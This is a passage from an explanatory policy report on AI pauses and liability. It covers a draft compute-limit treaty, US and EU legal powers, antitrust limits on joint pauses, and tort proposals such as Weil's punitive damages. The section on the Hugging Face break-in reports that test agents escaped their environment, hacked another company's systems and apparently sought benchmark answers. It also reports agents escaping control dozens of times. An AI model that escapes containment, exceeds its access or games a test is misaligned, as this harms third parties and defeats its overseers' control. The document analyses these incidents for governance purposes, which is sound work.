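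The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. The cluster of 100,000 Rubin GPUs from the earlier examples would reach the 10²⁴ limit in about 19 minutes. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, and developers would have to show the technical body all their training code and data. The treaty would count operations in two ways and use the higher total, to avoid arguments over number formats.

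Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and move it into a declared facility, though the owners would keep their clusters and could use them remotely. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, and few individuals had that many. By NVIDIA's figures for 8-bit work, two Rubin GPUs now exceed the limit. Countries would update their registers at least every 90 days and announce transfers 14 days in advance. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so owners could not hide chips by writing them off.

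The draft also envisages chips that the Executive Council could switch off remotely if inspectors couldn't verify what the chips were doing. This resembles a soft pause, except that the council could apply it to a single site or country. Because the council needs consensus, neither founding member could use this power without the other's agreement, but together they could use it on anyone else.

Enforcement begins with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, members could take other steps to disrupt the development of superintelligence, presumably including sabotage or military force. The researchers consider it an advantage that chips concentrated in declared facilities would be easier to disable, because this would deter violations. Countries that did not join would have great difficulty buying AI chips or the machines that make them.

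The effect of inaction varies across the draft treaty. A monitored training run can't start without its approvals, and an emergency restriction lapses after 30 days. Any other change needs both governments' agreement, so either could keep the treaty's limits in force indefinitely. The draft also allows limits on chip production, so that a government that withdrew would not have a large stockpile.

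The researchers admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they propose working toward it in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build trust.

### The record of the nuclear treaty

The draft borrows much of its structure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues against an AI version mainly by citing that treaty's record. It says there were five recognised nuclear powers when countries ratified the treaty, and four more have acquired the bomb since. In its account, most American allies went without nuclear weapons because the United States promised to defend them, and the treaty did little. North Korea and Pakistan built theirs anyway, and many South Koreans now want their country to do the same.

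The count is slightly unfair because historians generally believe Israel had its first weapons by about 1967, before the treaty opened for signature. That leaves India, Pakistan and North Korea as the only new nuclear powers in more than half a century. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. Nobody can know how many countries would have built bombs without the treaty. The MIRI researchers say it generally gets credit for keeping the number down.

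The NPT's record is not good enough for their purpose, however. They consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so one violation would be too many. Their draft therefore has members help stop outsiders, which the NPT doesn't require. A soft pause of one or two years is easier, since it needs to hold only until defences improve. A treaty that lost one country every 15 or 20 years might be good enough for that.

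The Free Beacon's point about alliances is harder to answer. Countries give up powerful weapons more readily when they have a strong protector, and the United States can't offer China that protection. The newspaper adds that Chinese hackers have already used a freely available model to attack Taiwanese government websites. With cyberattacks so common, it argues, no sensible leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools in the hope that others would punish an attacker. This objection applies more to Buterin's pause, which would switch off most defensive AI, than to MIRI's treaty, which lets existing models keep running.

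### What the two governments have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, using Trump's preferred term for the technology, while Beijing's otherwise very similar announcement called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes China's foreign ministry as saying that it "respects the US side's wording".

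Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping people in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two sides. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

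The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports his view that the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. In the same interview, he argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

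Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure AI "remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese summary of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI. But three days earlier, Washington had further restricted China's access to advanced chips and overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

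Nothing the two governments have announced would limit training or computing power. The United States is still trying to slow China's AI while keeping its own at full speed, which is the opposite of the equal treatment Buterin wants. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that current relations allow, according to VOA. An incident channel could still be useful preparation, because a government that asked the other to stop its chips would need a trusted way to explain why.

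### Which American laws could require it

No American statute was written to pause AI. Several give the government powers over chips, companies or communications that it might try to use.

| Law | What it lets the government do | Could it put controls in new chips? | Could it idle working chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | License or forbid exports of sensitive technology | Yes, as a condition of export | Not in American data centres serving domestic customers |
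| Defense Production Act (1950) | Give defence orders priority and allocate materials, services and facilities | Perhaps, through defence orders | Perhaps, but this use is untested |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Block dealings in which foreigners have an interest, during a declared emergency | Unlikely | Perhaps for some foreign customers |
| Communications Act, section 706 (1934) | Close wire-communication facilities during a war or threat of war | No | Only if courts count data centres as such facilities |

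Export controls are the firmest legal basis for requiring a hardware lock. They already cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the Commerce Department could refuse to license exports of AI chips that lack a lock. Manufacturers might then put the lock in every chip to avoid making two versions, but the law wouldn't require it in chips sold to American customers.

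The AI Futures Project mentions the Defense Production Act as a possible way to control the supply of computing power. Congress passed the act during the Korean War to get military goods made. It lets the president allocate facilities, so a president could try to reserve most of the country's AI chips for national defence and then leave them idle. A judge might well regard that as a misuse of a law meant to increase production. The act also limits control over the civilian market, and most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them.

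President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make developers report plans for training runs above 10²⁶ operations and companies report very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a future president could use the same power to start a census of chips.

In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had neither. A president who shut down private data centres without a clear statute would face the same argument, and probably claims for compensation.

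States also have some authority. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires many new large electricity users, including data centres of 75 megawatts or more, to have equipment that allows them to be disconnected when the grid is short of power. The same equipment could be used to enforce a pause, but the law authorises disconnection only in electricity emergencies.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that some of its proposals for slowing frontier companies, including an agency that can compel them to accept audits, may need an act of Congress. A new statute would be much safer than any existing one, because it could specify what triggers a pause, how long it can last and which official is responsible.

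### What the EU can restrict

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. A developer that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers apply to models, and the act gives the Commission no authority to switch off the chips they run on. The powers are also tied to the European market, so the Commission could keep an American model away from European customers while its developer continued to use it at home, perhaps to build the next one. The act generally excludes research and development before a model goes on the market, as well as systems used only for military purposes, although armies are the users Buterin worries about most.

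### When rivals agree to slow down

Companies could pause without any new law, but agreeing to pause together might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight, an American law firm, courts treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output for its own sake as illegal "per se", without examining their effects. They judge other kinds of cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

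An agreement to slow AI could look like a restriction on output. According to Holland & Knight, a court would react very differently to "we will collectively slow capability development" than to a joint investment in safety research that left each company free to set its own timetable. Amodei's suggestions include common limits on training compute and on the use of AI to improve AI, both of which are closer to a collective slowdown than to joint research.

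A safety motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree among themselves to pause. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society that forbade engineers to compete on price, on the ground that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled. Unlike the delay the carmakers were accused of, an AI pause would be a safety measure, but it would also involve rivals agreeing not to outdo each other.

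A company that pauses alone, as OpenAI did in its 2026 pauses, runs no such risk because section 1 requires an agreement. If OpenAI had first obtained a promise from Anthropic to stop too, customers could have sued both companies for three times their losses.

Existing antitrust safe harbours cover only part of what a joint pause would need. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research, and it limits damages to the actual loss if the companies notify the government. But its definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict a member's other research. Companies could use the Act to set up a shared safety laboratory, but not to agree to train smaller models.

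Federal agencies reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats in a 2014 policy statement. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers the statement a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities but says it doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. A favourable answer would state the department's current intentions but wouldn't prevent private lawsuits.

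Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Section 708 might fit a joint pause better than the other safe harbours, but only if the president wanted a pause.

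AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Amodei says he wants a narrow waiver, and Altman says OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, before further negotiations. Congressional leaders had not released the bill's final text by 4 December.

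The regulators are sceptical of an antitrust exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as quoted by Mondaq. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room to coordinate on safety and offered to meet any company with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, agreed that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption. None of these assurances clearly covers an agreement to stop training. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further than the officials and call the request for an exemption a ruse.

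The companies' antitrust problem would largely disappear if the government ordered the pause, because a company that obeys the law is not making an agreement with its rivals. The companies could also lobby for such an order together, and the Supreme Court has generally protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961.

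## Who pays when an AI system causes harm

Buterin would turn to a soft pause only if liability rules proved too weak, so the case for the pause depends partly on how well those rules could work. Liability compensates victims, and the prospect of paying gives people a reason to prevent accidents, but a rule that does one of these well may do the other badly.

### One accident under three rules

Suppose a small shipping company uses an AI agent to chase unpaid invoices. The agent runs on a large developer's model, which the shipping company rents through a cloud service. While looking for a missing invoice, the agent finds a password online, uses it to enter a hospital's computers and deletes files that it mistakes for duplicates. The hospital spends $2 million restoring its records. A patient whose operation is delayed suffers lasting injuries, which a court would value at $3 million.

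Under negligence, the victims have to show that somebody owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused the harm. American courts often compare costs, using a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. On his formula, it is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Say the developer could have monitored the agent for $100,000. If monitoring would have cut the chance of this accident by four percentage points, its expected benefit was:

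0.04 × $5 million = $200,000

The developer was therefore negligent. If monitoring would have cut the chance of harm by only one percentage point, its benefit would have been $50,000. In that case the developer acted reasonably, and the victims bear the loss.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product, and the victim doesn't have to identify anyone's careless act. Every copy of a model is the same, so the patient would have to argue that its design was defective or that the developer gave too little warning. American courts often judge a design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which again means comparing costs. They also disagree about whether software is a product. The hospital would have more trouble than the patient, because product liability and negligence usually exclude purely financial losses, and it is unclear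 whether deleted files count as damaged property.

Under strict liability, the developer pays because its agent caused the harm, however careful it was. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives two familiar examples. Somebody who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger has to compensate the people it injures, as Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, explains, because these activities are uncommon and remain very dangerous even when people take care. (The traditional rule covers physical harm, so the hospital might need a new law to recover its $2 million.)

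Strict liability also affects whether a developer sells a product at all. Suppose agents like this one earn their developer $4 million a year and cause $5 million of harm a year despite every reasonable precaution. If the developer is liable only for negligence, it keeps selling them because it doesn't have to pay for that harm. Under strict liability, it would lose $1 million a year, so it stops selling them.

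### Users, deployers, developers and owners of equipment

Buterin likes liability because it applies to whatever causes the harm, so lawmakers don't have to guess what dangerous AI will look like. He considers three groups who could pay: users, deployers (companies that offer AI as a service) and developers.

Buterin thinks liability for users gives the best incentives, because the user decides exactly what the AI is used for. Users who had to pay for accidents would want what he calls "mecha suits for the human mind", tools that respond to them regularly, rather than autonomous systems that might act in ways they didn't intend. Developers would also have less reason to keep their models secret, check customers' identities or refuse to serve whole countries.

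But the shipping company probably can't pay $5 million, and nobody can sue an anonymous user. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI developer is large enough to be worth suing, and that such customers would insist on safe products. This should work for accidents common enough for customers to learn about, but it would work badly for a rare catastrophe that no customer has seen or could afford. Buterin accepts that somebody with more money also needs a reason to be careful.

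Deployers and developers usually have the money to pay for harm, and they strongly influence how safe a model is. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, complicate this because they may have no deployer, and their developer can't control what other people do with them. Buterin considers the problem manageable because he expects the most powerful models to be closed. He suggests a general "tax" on control: people may build things they don't control, but anyone who keeps control has to use some of it, say 20%, for society's purposes. However, a developer might then reduce its liability by publishing its weights, after which nobody could withdraw the model if it proved dangerous.

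Buterin also proposes making the owners or operators of any equipment liable if an AI takes it over, for example by hacking, and uses it to cause catastrophic harm. If the agent had used the hospital's computers to shut down a power grid, the hospital would owe money to the people who lost power. Buterin wants to give everyone a reason to secure the world's infrastructure, especially its computers and biology laboratories.

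That is a sensible incentive for a cloud company with thousands of servers and a security department. The rule is much harsher on a small clinic, which might do everything its advisers recommended and still owe more than it owns. An owner who fears liability also has a reason to hide a break-in when other people urgently need to know about it. Lawmakers could limit the rule to owners who neglect basic security, but it would then be close to ordinary negligence.

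Buterin adds that liability should not apply everywhere, because small innovators benefit from experimenting without fear of lawsuits. He also admits that liability does not reach armies and others who are above the law.

### Charging for catastrophes in advance

Weil has developed a more detailed plan around strict liability. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Developers collect the profits from frontier AI, while strangers bear much of the risk. If developers had to pay for the harm, they would take that risk into account.
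2. Negligence achieves this only where victims can prove a specific failure of care. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, so there may be no established precaution that the developer neglected.
3. Courts or legislatures should therefore apply strict liability.
4. Even strict liability can't make a company pay more than it has, and most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes far too large for anyone to compensate.
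5. Courts should therefore charge for the risk of catastrophe earlier, by adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil describes punitive damages as a way to "pull forward" the harm that nobody could compensate later. American courts normally reserve these damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would base them on how much danger the developer created.

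A made-up example shows how the sums work. A company worth $100 billion releases an agent that could cause two kinds of harm:

| | Chance | Harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivable accident | 1 in 100 | $50 million | $500,000 |
| Catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | $10 trillion | $100 million |

Nearly all the expected harm comes from the catastrophe, but the company can't pay for it. To charge the company for the catastrophe through the survivable accident, a court would divide the expected cost of the catastrophe by the chance of the accident:

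$100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion

This punitive award would come on top of $50 million in compensation. Over many such releases, companies would pay an amount equal to the expected harm.

Suppose that for $20 million the company could halve the chance of both events. This would prevent about $50 million of expected harm, so the company ought to do it. Without punitive damages, the company would save only $250,000 in expected compensation, plus $500,000 from the smaller chance of losing its whole $100 billion business, so it would not spend the $20 million. With punitive damages, it would save about $50 million and pay for the precaution.

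The award in the example is 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A legislature might reduce this problem by calling the payment something else, such as a charge for risk, but companies would challenge it.

A company could also prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose a $5 million filter stops 90% of the survivable accidents and none of the catastrophes. With the award fixed at $10 billion, the company's expected liability would fall from about $100 million to $10 million, although the total expected harm would barely change. The filter would also prevent most of the smaller accidents that could have warned people of a catastrophe.

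Weil recognises this problem. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller harm also reduce the risk of the larger one. In the example, the filter is the cheapest way to prevent the smaller harm, so the punitive award would be small or zero. That avoids rewarding the company for the wrong precaution, but it also means the company pays little or nothing for the risk of catastrophe. His plan works well only where small accidents and catastrophes have the same causes.

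Weil is highly confident that current American law requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, but *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the plan, acknowledges that his remedies are "much more controversial". Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, for example, see liability mostly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate AI properly. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the core problem with frontier AI.

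### Bankrupt developers and missing evidence

A person or company that can't pay what a court awards is judgment-proof. Weil's punitive damages are meant to deal with developers that a catastrophe would bankrupt, but the damages themselves can also bankrupt a developer. A company worth $2 billion can lose at most $2 billion whether the award is $3 billion or $10 billion, so the larger award gives it no more reason to be careful. Small developers would also have an advantage over large ones, because they could take the same risks with less to lose.

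All three rules require the victim to prove causation, which is hard when several models, users and pieces of software contributed to the harm. Suppose a criminal uses one company's model to plan a cyberattack but could have used either of two others just as easily. The company can argue that the attack would have happened without its model. Courts have sometimes relaxed this requirement. In 1980, the California Supreme Court allowed women harmed by the drug DES to recover damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because the women could not tell whose pills their mothers had taken. That approach may fit AI less well, because AI models differ a great deal while DES was much the same whoever made it.

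Evidence is especially scarce for open-weight models, since people can run them on their own machines and delete the records. Strict liability would also be harsh on developers who publish such models. A university laboratory might earn nothing from a model and owe millions because a stranger removed the model's safeguards. The counterargument is that developers should think hard before publishing a model they can't recall, and strict liability gives them a reason to. But many useful small models would probably disappear along with the dangerous ones unless the rule applied only above some level of capability.

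Lawsuits take years, and frontier models can change completely in that time. Nobody can sue after a catastrophe that destroys the courts. Defenders of liability reply that a developer that expects to pay damages in 2030 has a reason to be careful today. But the developer needs some idea of what a court would award, and it will have very little until courts have decided a few cases. If a dangerous capability arrives before then, liability will have had little chance to make developers more careful.

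### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

Compulsory insurance answers some of these objections. Drivers must have insurance before going on the road, and developers could likewise have to show that they can pay for harm before releasing a model. In a talk announced by Harvard College (2026), Weil combined strict liability and punitive damages with an insurance requirement that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. The insurer would have a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards, and a high premium could slow a risky project before anything went wrong.

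However, insurers set premiums using records of past accidents, and there are no such records for AI catastrophes. They also rely on few customers having accidents at the same time, but one flaw in a popular model could affect thousands of customers in a day. California also bars insurers from covering punitive damages, so unless the state changed that rule, insurance would not help a developer pay the kind of award Weil wants.

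Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when insurers would not cover a large nuclear accident and companies would not build reactors without cover. Its solution was the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has since extended to the end of 2065. The operator of a large reactor has to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the large reactors in the country, roughly 95 of them, contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. The total is:

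$0.5 billion + 95 × $0.166 billion ≈ $16 billion

After a serious nuclear accident, operators have to give up several defences, including the argument that they took reasonable care, so victims get something close to strict liability. Because operators share the cost, victims don't depend on a single company staying solvent, and each operator has a reason to care about the others' safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants.

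The Act's main limit is that once the $16 billion is gone, the industry owes nothing more, and Congress decides whether to help. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190 billion, including clean-up and decommissioning. The American scheme would have covered less than a tenth of that. For the largest accidents, Price-Anderson does nearly the opposite of what Weil wants, because it relieves operators of the cost that he would charge developers in advance.

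AI also has far fewer companies to share the bill. If four frontier developers each promised $10 billion, the combined $40 billion would cover 0.4% of the $10 trillion catastrophe in the example. That would still be very useful after an accident like the one at the hospital, or one a thousand times worse. Congress created the scheme partly to get reactors built, and an AI version might encourage developers to go faster.

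### What European law covers

The EU comes closest to having strict liability for AI. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software as a product, and its preamble makes clear that this includes AI systems. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so older models remain under the 1985 rules.

That date is also the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. A victim can't sue a private company under a directive alone. If a parliament misses the deadline, courts will have to apply existing national law, though they must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

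A victim still has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but the new directive makes this easier. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is probably right. The old directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical products at €70 million or more, but the new one does not.

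The injured patient could use these rules if the accident happened in the EU. The hospital couldn't, because only natural persons can claim and the directive excludes data and property used solely for professional purposes. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects the university laboratory. A company that builds the laboratory's model into a commercial product can still be liable for it.

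A manufacturer can still usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence matters a lot for AI because a frontier developer might use it when a new model behaves strangely. Member states can remove the defence in some circumstances, but where it applies, the rule is considerably weaker than Weil's.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts presume a causal link between a company's fault and what its AI system did, and covered victims outside the product rules. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Companies like the hospital therefore depend on the ordinary negligence rules of their own country.

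### American bills and California's new law

In the United States, liability for accidents is mostly state law. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to add federal liability rules for AI. Their bill would define AI systems as products and let individuals, states and the US attorney general sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. A deployer would face the same liability if it substantially changed the system or intentionally misused it. Developers could not use their terms of service to avoid liability under the bill. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

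The bill would let states keep stronger rules, but there is a larger dispute over whether federal law should pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft legislation that would override many of them. Congress could override state liability rules, including negligence law, though an executive order can't. If Congress did so without creating a federal replacement, victims would be worse off than they are now.

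A 2025 California law prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). They can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm or whether anyone could have foreseen it.

The March 2025 version of another California law, SB 813, would have given developers civil immunity for harm from any AI model that a private, state-approved organisation had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The legislature removed the immunity before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026.

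For now, SB 813 changes very little about who pays. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), if somebody sues a developer for harm, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A jury could treat a good audit as evidence of reasonable care and still find the developer negligent. Failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself create liability. The scheme is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January, as Senator McNerney's office explains, but the state has until 2028 to publish the requirements for auditors.

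### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents find and exploit software flaws. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, about 700 agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models and data.

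The agents first reached a machine outside OpenAI and launched the attack from there. They used two flaws in the system that processes Hugging Face's datasets. One exposed passwords and other secrets, and the other let the agents run their own code. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of their actions between 9 and 13 July. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for the benchmark's solutions. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar benchmark.

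OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user at once, so Buterin's choice between them makes no difference here. The choice of liability rule makes a large one:

| Rule | Would OpenAI owe Hugging Face? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Quite possibly | The loss may be purely financial |
| American product liability | Probably not | OpenAI was testing the models, not selling them |
| The EU's revised directive | No | Companies can't claim |
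| Strict liability | Yes, for the kinds of loss it covers | A court must first class such tests as abnormally dangerous |
| Weil's punitive damages | Yes, an extra sum | Nobody knows how likely a catastrophe was |
| Liability for owners of equipment | No | It applies to the owners, and only after a catastrophe |

Hugging Face would have good evidence of negligence. OpenAI has said that the main model was an internal one running with reduced safeguards. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI would point to the two flaws, and if a California jury found Hugging Face 20% responsible, it would cut the award by 20%. The larger obstacle is that Hugging Face mostly lost staff time, which courts often refuse to compensate when nobody is injured and no property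 is damaged.

The size of a punitive award would depend almost entirely on a guess about the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a test like this had a one in ten chance of causing such a break-in and a one in a million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. Weil's method would then give an award of $100 million. If the chance of catastrophe were one in 10,000, the award would be $10 billion. Expert witnesses could defend either probability, and a judge would have no accident records to check it against.

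If the agents had gone on to cause a catastrophe, Buterin's rule for equipment owners would have made Hugging Face and the owner of the launchpad owe money for it, which would have seemed odd because both were victims. The two flaws show why he wants owners to improve their security. But Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and alerted OpenAI, and it might have been slower to do so if it had expected to owe money.

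Liability rules deter little if victims can't afford to use them. Hugging Face has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*.

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September. The agents had not attacked LASST, so it relied on California's Unfair Competition Law and argued that the incident had forced it to divert staff and resources. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. LASST wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission, or causing its agents to do so. A private plaintiff can't get damages under this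 law, so Hugging Face would receive no money even if LASST won. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

LASST also has to address OpenAI's state of mind, because it accuses the company of breaking California's computer-access law, which covers people who access a computer "knowingly" and without permission. OpenAI's staff did not tell the agents to attack Hugging Face, but LASST says employees or officers either knew or were wilfully blind, because they disabled safeguards and set tasks the agents could not solve as intended. California's ban on blaming the AI may not help LASST much, since it would still have to prove what someone at OpenAI knew.

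California itself sued on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its testing and created a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a whole community. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, though it had publicly reported only 27 cases. Not all of the 80-plus incidents were successful attacks. The complaint also covers the 20 September escape that led OpenAI to pause training. Bonta alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours.

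The state wants an injunction, any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would come to:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

Counting each of the 17,600 recovered actions separately would bring the penalties to $88 million. An OpenAI spokesman said the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). As of 17 November, no court had ruled on the claims.

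Florida has asked for something closer to a pause. The Florida Attorney General (2026) sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, before the attack. Lotz reports that on 28 September the Attorney General asked the court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. Such an order would apply only to OpenAI, so its competitors could continue developing theirs.

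### Does existing law already suffice?

Plaintiffs are already bringing claims over AI harm under existing law. A coalition of state attorneys general told Altman in August that OpenAI may already have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, according to City & State PA (2026). Another case, over harm linked to ChatGPT, includes claims for strict product liability, negligence and unfair competition, according to Tech Observer. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, argues that a law against breaking into computers should still apply when an AI system does it.

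People who think existing law is enough can add that judges have adapted it before. American courts extended negligence and product liability to cars and medicines case by case, without having to predict the technology. A court could also classify frontier AI as abnormally dangerous under the existing rule, which would impose much of the strict liability Weil proposes without new legislation. New statutes can also leave victims worse off, as the immunity in the first version of SB 813 would have done.

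This argument is fairly strong for ordinary accidents, because somebody will probably compensate the injured patient, even if it takes years of litigation to decide who. It is weaker for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where the victim lacked the resources to sue, the nonprofit can't win damages, and the state's penalties might be as low as $400,000. It fails almost completely for a catastrophe, because existing law has no way to charge a developer beforehand for harm it could never pay for afterwards. Weil's punitive damages would fill that gap only if courts could estimate the risk and the developer could pay the award.

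## Combining liability with a pause

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out a general way to decide which harms to leave to the courts. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with safety rules on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the person who causes harm can pay for it, whether that person might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

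| | Ordinary AI accident | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more? | Developers and users. Favours liability | Nobody knows much, though governments can gather reports from many companies. Unclear |
| Can the injurer pay? | Usually. Favours liability | No. Favours a pause |
| Can it escape a lawsuit? | Sometimes. Favours liability, if courts raise damages to compensate | Often, since courts may have stopped working. Favours a pause |
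| What does it cost to run? | Nothing until an accident happens. Favours liability | A pause is cheap to hold in reserve and extremely expensive to use. Depends on how often governments use it |

The middle two points fit into one formula. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), a company deciding how careful to be counts an accident as costing it only:

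q × min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that somebody sues, h is the harm and y is everything the company owns. A developer worth $100 billion that victims sue half the time would expect to pay $2.5 million for a $5 million accident, or half the harm, but only $50 billion for a $10 trillion catastrophe, or 0.5% of the harm.

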